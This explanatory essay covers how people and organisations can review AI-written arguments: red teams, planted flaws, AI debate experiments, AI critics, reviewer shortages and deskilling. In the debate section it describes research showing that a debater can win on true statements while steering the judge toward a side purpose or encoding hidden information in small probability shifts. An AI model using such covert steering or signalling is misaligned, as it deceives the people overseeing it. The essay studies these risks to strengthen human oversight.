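A red team tries to defeat an argument, whereas an ordinary reviewer can do their job by approving a sound one. The term comes from military exercises. Typically an organisation gives the team the underlying data and a fixed amount of time, pays it for each flaw it finds, and asks someone independent to confirm that the flaws are real. Without that confirmation, the team has a reason to report trivial faults as serious ones.

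Scholars have used such rewards for a long time. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has paid readers $2.56 for each error they found in his books. A programme at the University of Bern called ERROR pays people to check published research and gives them a bonus if they find mistakes.

Finding someone who actually disagrees is more effective than assigning someone to disagree. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member played devil's advocate with groups in which one member really held the minority view. The real dissenters prompted more original thinking. An organisation that already knows a qualified sceptic should probably hire that person.

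An organisation can also disregard a red team's success. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted his tactics. An organisation can guard against this by deciding in advance which findings would make it drop the argument under review.

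If a red team finds no flaws in an argument, the organisation has to know how good the team is before it can draw any conclusion. Suppose an argument is 80% likely to be sound before the review, and the team never reports false flaws. If the team finds nothing, that likelihood rises to about 91% if the team catches 60% of flaws, but only to about 83% if it catches 20%.

### Planted flaws

Airports measure how well their screeners perform by testing them. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' ordinary records could not have shown this, because they include only the items that screeners find.

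An organisation can test a review panel in the same way, by mixing arguments with known flaws into the panel's normal work. It should include sound arguments too, since a panel that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the panel catches 14 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. With 20 planted flaws, the organisation can therefore identify a very poor panel but can't tell a good one from a mediocre one.

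The results also show whether reviewers' errors are correlated. If each reviewer catches about 30% of the planted flaws but five together catch only half, they are missing many of the same flaws, and the organisation needs a different kind of reviewer.

Planting flaws matters because reviewers can underestimate how many flaws remain if they rely only on the ones they find by themselves. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a long argument and another finds 10, including six of the same ones. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 20, and four remain undiscovered. But if another 20 are invisible to both reviewers, 24 remain, and the overlap would be the same.

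The planted flaws have to resemble the system's own mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model accepted more of a stronger model's natural mistakes than of the wrong answers the stronger model had been told to defend. The best source of flaws is therefore the system's past arguments that turned out to be wrong.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The person judging the debate does not have to master the subject if each system points out the other's mistakes. This works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose, which may not be true of the obfuscated arguments described earlier.

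Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both on 121 claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Each judge gave an answer, spent three rounds reading AI arguments and asking questions, and then answered again.

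| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate protected people from a persuasive but wrong adviser. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. The final advantage of debate was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among sceptical ones, and the latter could be due to chance.

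Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. Debate judges were more likely to be right when they were confident, and 75% of the judgements they made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct.

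The weaker AI judges did not benefit consistently. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. One likely reason is that most of the models already knew many of the answers. In earlier experiments that the study reviews, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

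Consultancy is easy to beat, because few people would consult an AI system that was wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test. They chose difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told their 192 participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

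Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare any method of oversight with simply accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, relying instead on a judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate would lower accuracy. Debate is more promising for settling a single step that someone has already given a specific reason to doubt than for deciding whether to believe the system at all.

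Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (September 2026) pointed out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and so can choose a set that also serves another purpose. In an invented example, a system might correctly argue that a class of drugs lowers blood pressure but cite only one manufacturer's drugs. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also come to favour that manufacturer's product.

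They prove a version of this for a debate about the steps of a computation. One debater estimates a probability at each step, and the other may challenge an estimate only if it is too far off. The first debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly to convey something unrelated to the question and still win. These small shifts add up, like the bias of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. One toss reveals almost nothing about the bias, but 10,000 tosses will produce more heads than tails about 98% of the time.

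Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many steps, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. Their result is about how much the debate reveals, and they did not test whether it changes what people believe.

### AI systems as critics

An AI critic that is often wrong is still useful to a reviewer if it reports specific flaws that the reviewer can check. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large test in which his team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for counterexamples.

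| Most serious problem reported | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: clear intention, but not literally true | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| None found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

Gehrunger says that each counterexample was then verified, but not whether a person or a model did it. This greatly affects how far the figures can be trusted, since a model might confirm another model's misreading of a theorem. The figures also miss some flaws, because a search for counterexamples can only expose false theorems. It would have missed the flaw in Kempe's proof, whose theorem is true.

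The 1.5% is just two papers, where the earlier rate would have predicted about eight. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors now run an AI check before they post a paper, as many colleagues have told him they do. He also suggests a less welcome explanation, that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI's argument.

AI critics are also fast. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had spent almost 12 years trying to prove a broader version of the hypothesis without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and the two had planned another year of work. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems "identified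 with the assistance of different AI models". A person reading the whole draft in that time would have had about 30 seconds per page.

This case does not show how good the critics were. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Vakil did not describe the problems or say whether the strategy was correct. It adds that Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems, so readers could see without an AI that the draft was incomplete. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps, while Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Mathematicians were still working through it a week later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

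A critic's general verdict is much less useful than a specific objection. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol called one of OpenAI's October results "a serious hallucination" when its writer asked the model about it. A reviewer can't do much with that verdict unless the model also names a step that fails.

### Critics with the author's blind spots

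An AI critic may make the same mistakes as the AI author, especially if both are versions of one model. It may also find the author's explanation convincing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on proposed answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, keeping each answer fixed while varying the explanation that came with it.

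| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell them apart. They missed far more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy alone therefore hides most of the increase in missed errors.

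GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations. When it judged the answers without seeing the explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of the 14 judges. It may have the same blind spots as a judge that it had as a writer, but it also rejected few right answers, so it may just be lenient. Two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so explanations do not mislead every judge. Cai and colleagues found that warning the judges, or making them solve the problem first, helped only some models.

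Reviewers should use a critic from a different developer than the model that wrote the argument and, where possible, have it test the conclusion before showing it the argument. Two critics that agree may not be independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### A design for one high-stakes argument

Suppose a health service receives a 60-page AI-written argument for giving patients over 80 a lower dose of a common blood thinner. If the argument is wrong, some of these patients will have strokes. The table shows what each part of a review would add, using 100 imagined versions of the argument with one flaw each. The flaw is in the medical reasoning in 50 versions, in the statistics in 30, and in the sources or data in 20, such as a misquoted trial. Each row adds one part to the review, and all the rates are invented.

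| Part added | Medical flaws left | Statistical flaws left | Source and data flaws left | Detection rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30% |
| A second clinician | 8 | 30 | 20 | 42% |
| A statistician | 8 | 9 | 20 | 63% |
| A check of sources and data | 8 | 9 | 5 | 78% |
| An AI critic from another developer | 6 | 6 | 4 | 84% |
| A red team | 3 | 3 | 2 | 92% |

The clinicians and the statistician read the argument separately and submit written objections before seeing anyone else's. In this example clinicians see only medical flaws, so they would never catch more than half the flaws, however many clinicians the service hired. If the service could afford only two reviewers, it should choose one clinician and one statistician.

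A fourth person compares every important citation with the original and reruns the calculations from the raw data. The AI critic runs after the human reviewers have committed to their findings, so that its list of flaws doesn't influence their reading. It raises the share of flaws caught by only six percentage points, but costs almost nothing. If it shared all the author's blind spots and found nothing, the full review would still catch 89% of flaws.

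The red team then gets the data, everyone's objections and two weeks to look for flaws. It earns a reward for any confirmed flaw that the others missed. It should include a doctor who already doubts that the lower dose is safe.

Two adjudicators who took no part in the search decide which objections are valid. For each disputed objection, the author's system and a rival system each write a page on only the step being challenged, and the adjudicators record their views before they confer. If either adjudicator thinks the flaw is real, the service asks for a corrected argument or further evidence.

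Suppose that 80% of such arguments are sound and that the adjudicators accept 90% of the sound ones. An accepted argument would have about an 84% chance of being sound after one clinician's review and about a 98% chance after the full review.

The service shouldn't trust the 98% figure until it has tested the panel on earlier arguments with known flaws. If the panel caught 14 of 20, its true detection rate would probably be below 92%. If that rate were 70%, an accepted argument would have only about a 92% chance of being sound.

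The service can also try the lower dose in a few clinics first, which might reveal a problem that no reader could find, such as local patients being frailer than those in the trials. But a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If four in 200 patients would normally have a stroke in a year and the lower dose caused one more, there would probably be about five strokes in a trial of 200 patients, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

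## Whether there will be enough skilled reviewers

The full review of the blood-thinner argument would take six people and a red team. A health service could staff reviews like that for a few arguments a year. How many more it can review depends on how many reviewers it has, how skilled they are and how many hours each can spare.

Suppose 20 reviewers each have ten hours a month and spend two hours on each argument, so they can review 100 a month. If 120 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. The reviewers can avoid this by spending an hour and 40 minutes on each argument, but they will catch fewer of the flawed ones. The table assumes that 20% of arguments are flawed, that reviewers catch 60% of the flawed ones in two-hour reviews, and that with each minute of reading they catch the same share of those still undetected.

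| Arguments per month | Time for each | Detection rate | Flawed arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 60% | 8 |
| 120 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 53% | 11 |
| 200 | 1 hour | 37% | 25 |

When the number of arguments doubles, the number of flawed ones that get through more than triples, because there are more flawed arguments and the reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

### More work than people can review

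Software companies have already reached this point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. After ten months, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

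The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
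| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment still rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewer looked at rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the delay came from the reviewers rather than from extra repairs.

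Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The company accepted 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91% before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the dropped human reviews had caught few serious flaws, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. However, these measures cover only faults that somebody noticed and dealt with quickly. They would miss an undiscovered security hole, or working code that nobody will be able to maintain in three years.

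This was one company with unusually generous access to AI, but public software projects show a partly similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

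*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that reviewers approved AI-assisted work faster and scrutinized it less when it came from people who had little to do with the existing code than when it came from core members of the project. Reviewers with too much to read should do the reverse and concentrate on the riskiest submissions.

Academic reviewers face a similar increase. The NeurIPS conference received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Several large machine-learning conferences now require authors to review other people's papers, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of submissions. Many of the extra reviewers are beginners, however. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, explaining that language models had made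 such papers quick and easy to write. This reduces the work of arXiv's moderators by relying on journals and conferences to check these papers.

Mathematicians may soon have more proofs than they can read, even without further releases like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website Trombetti created where people can post AI-generated proofs and record which ones they have checked, repaired or recognised as already known. This should save time by keeping two groups from unknowingly checking the same argument. But Trombetti has posted AI-generated papers there without checking every detail. If many people do the same, the site will also make it easier to leave the checking to others.

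### Losing a practised skill

Extra hours only help if the reviewers are good at the job. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling in the narrow sense, the loss of an existing ability, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it because AI did the work that would have taught it. Researchers have to test experienced people before and after they start using AI to detect the loss, and compare beginners who train with and without AI to detect the failure to learn.

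The best-known evidence of a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence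 interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking at the bowel, so the doctors may have been hurrying rather than losing skill. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had been lucky in the first three months.

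The AI-assisted examinations are another reason for doubt. A randomised trial had found that this software raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. The doctors may have got worse even with the software on, the patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may have helped less than in the trial. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In their published reply to letters about the study, they called the study "hypothesis-generating".

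Later studies have not found a lasting loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection rates without AI did not fall after the hospital introduced it, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved. However, the study covered only one centre, and the team included people who had developed the software. Doctors might also have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

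*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
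| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the software's help but did not clearly keep that gain without it.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to expert review, because most reviewers will continue to use AI. The estimates are also imprecise enough that a modest loss could have occurred in both countries. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the Polish study was the only direct evidence of skill loss found in its search of the clinical literature.

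### Never acquiring it

There is stronger evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised study from Anthropic, tested programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. PPC Land reports that the 52 participants completed tasks with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz on what they had just used. Those with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants with AI were not significantly faster on average.

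The AI group understood the concepts less well and was worse at reading and debugging code, the skills a person needs to check an AI's program. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, and that solving them seems to have helped people understand it.

Quiz scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who left the coding to it scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able to begin with. Participants also took the quiz right after a single session, so the results don't show whether the difference would last through a year of training.

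Other studies point the same way, but they have the same problem that people chose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without AI again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. This may be because elite users use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising.

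It is too early to conclude that people across whole professions are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that records of AI use, which cover millions of people, don't show what those people have learned. A company's juniors can therefore fall behind for years while its output rises and its ordinary statistics look good.

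### Hiring fewer trainees

A profession will also run short of reviewers if it stops hiring beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% since November 2022. In less exposed occupations, it had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

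Employers might have hired fewer juniors even without AI, because of remote work. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and a manager may be reluctant to hire a beginner who will rarely be in the same room as anyone who could train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for remote work. This counts against remote work as the whole explanation, but their measures describe occupations, so they can't show which firms had their juniors working from home.

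Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. That explanation is less likely because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

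Whatever the cause, the effect on expert review will come late. Suppose a profession hires 100 trainees a year, half of whom become senior reviewers after ten years and stay for another 20. It will have 1,000 senior reviewers. If it then cuts trainee hiring by 19%, it will still have 1,000 after ten years, but 905 after 20 years and 810 after 30. An employer that waits for a shortage before hiring more trainees will have to wait another ten years for them to qualify.

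### Does a reviewer need to be able to do the work?

Having fewer skilled people would matter less if reviewers could manage without the old skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about them. They compare this to calculators and autopilots. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* also notes that people have lost many cognitive skills over the centuries.

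The comparison with calculators works because a calculator is almost never wrong. Few people need long division to check one, though it helps to know roughly how large the answer should be. Mathematicians can likewise let the kernel check the steps of a formal proof. People can safely lose a skill once something else reliably catches the errors the skill used to catch. AI diagnoses and policy arguments have no such checker, so a reviewer still has to notice what the system missed. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the software's markings instead of growths.

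Reviewers don't need every skill required to produce the work they check. A reader can recognise an invented citation without being able to write the paper. But a reviewer who has never measured anything on an ultrasound scan may not notice that the AI measured from the wrong edge. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* argues that trainees who learn only with AI may never gain the competence to recognise its mistakes, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among people who perform ultrasound scans.

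AI may be able to teach these skills as well as displace them. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than the control group even in sessions without the guidance. The trainees did the stitching themselves, whereas the programmers who learned least had handed the coding to AI. This suggests AI helps train reviewers when it corrects or guides their work, but not when it does the work for them. The Norwegian doctors are a partial exception. They operated the camera themselves but didn't clearly retain the benefit of the software, which pointed to growths without teaching them how to search.

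AI can also save reviewers time, but how much depends on their skill. Suppose a paper takes two hours to review without AI, and an AI critic reports ten problems in it, only three of them real. A skilled reviewer who needs six minutes to judge each problem will finish in an hour, saving an hour. A reviewer new to this work might need 20 minutes for each, which adds up to more than three hours, longer than the review would have taken without AI, and still get some wrong.

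### Keeping reviewers in practice

Both van de Sande's group and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. This is sensible, but doctors in the Polish study worked without AI in 47% of examinations after its introduction, and their detection rate without it apparently still fell. If that decline was real, periods without AI are not enough. Doctors may also need to find out what they missed, for example by running the software on a recording after they have finished. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

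Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which may preserve their skill as well as guard against being swayed. In *Borrowed or kept?*, some people had to adopt an AI's output in a writing task, and others had to commit to their own position before consulting it. When they reasoned without AI 20 minutes later, those who had adopted its output did worse than people who had never used it, but those who had committed to a position first did not. The delay was only 20 minutes, so the result doesn't show what years of either habit would do to an expert.

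The remedy also uses up the time that AI was supposed to save if reviewers fully work out every answer first. An organisation could instead ask for an independent judgement on one argument in five, chosen at random, and let reviewers start from the AI's analysis on the rest. If an independent review takes two hours and an assisted one takes one, the average is an hour and 12 minutes. Reviewers would get regular practice, and the organisation would learn how good they are without help.

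Qualifying exams that prohibit AI could address the failure to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that contests with this rule admit people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice. Such an exam identifies skilled people but does not train the others, so a profession that relied on it alone might have too few reviewers, even if those it had were excellent.

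Paying reviewers is the most direct way to get more hours from them, but the evidence for it is modest. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested an offer of $250 per review. About 53% of the people offered money accepted the invitation to review, compared with 48% of those who weren't, and the paid reviews arrived about a day sooner but were no better. First Proof got much more from its referees with modest funding, but those referees had also agreed to set the time aside.

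Paying reviewers does not create new experts in the short run. If a hospital pays its best radiologist to review AI diagnoses, that radiologist has less time for patients or teaching. The hospital could instead pay trainees to review some of the same cases on their own, without AI, and then have the radiologist go through the differences with them. That would slow the radiologist down now, and the trainees would become skilled reviewers only years later, possibly after moving to another hospital. So each hospital has a reason to leave the training to others, even if all of them will need the reviewers.
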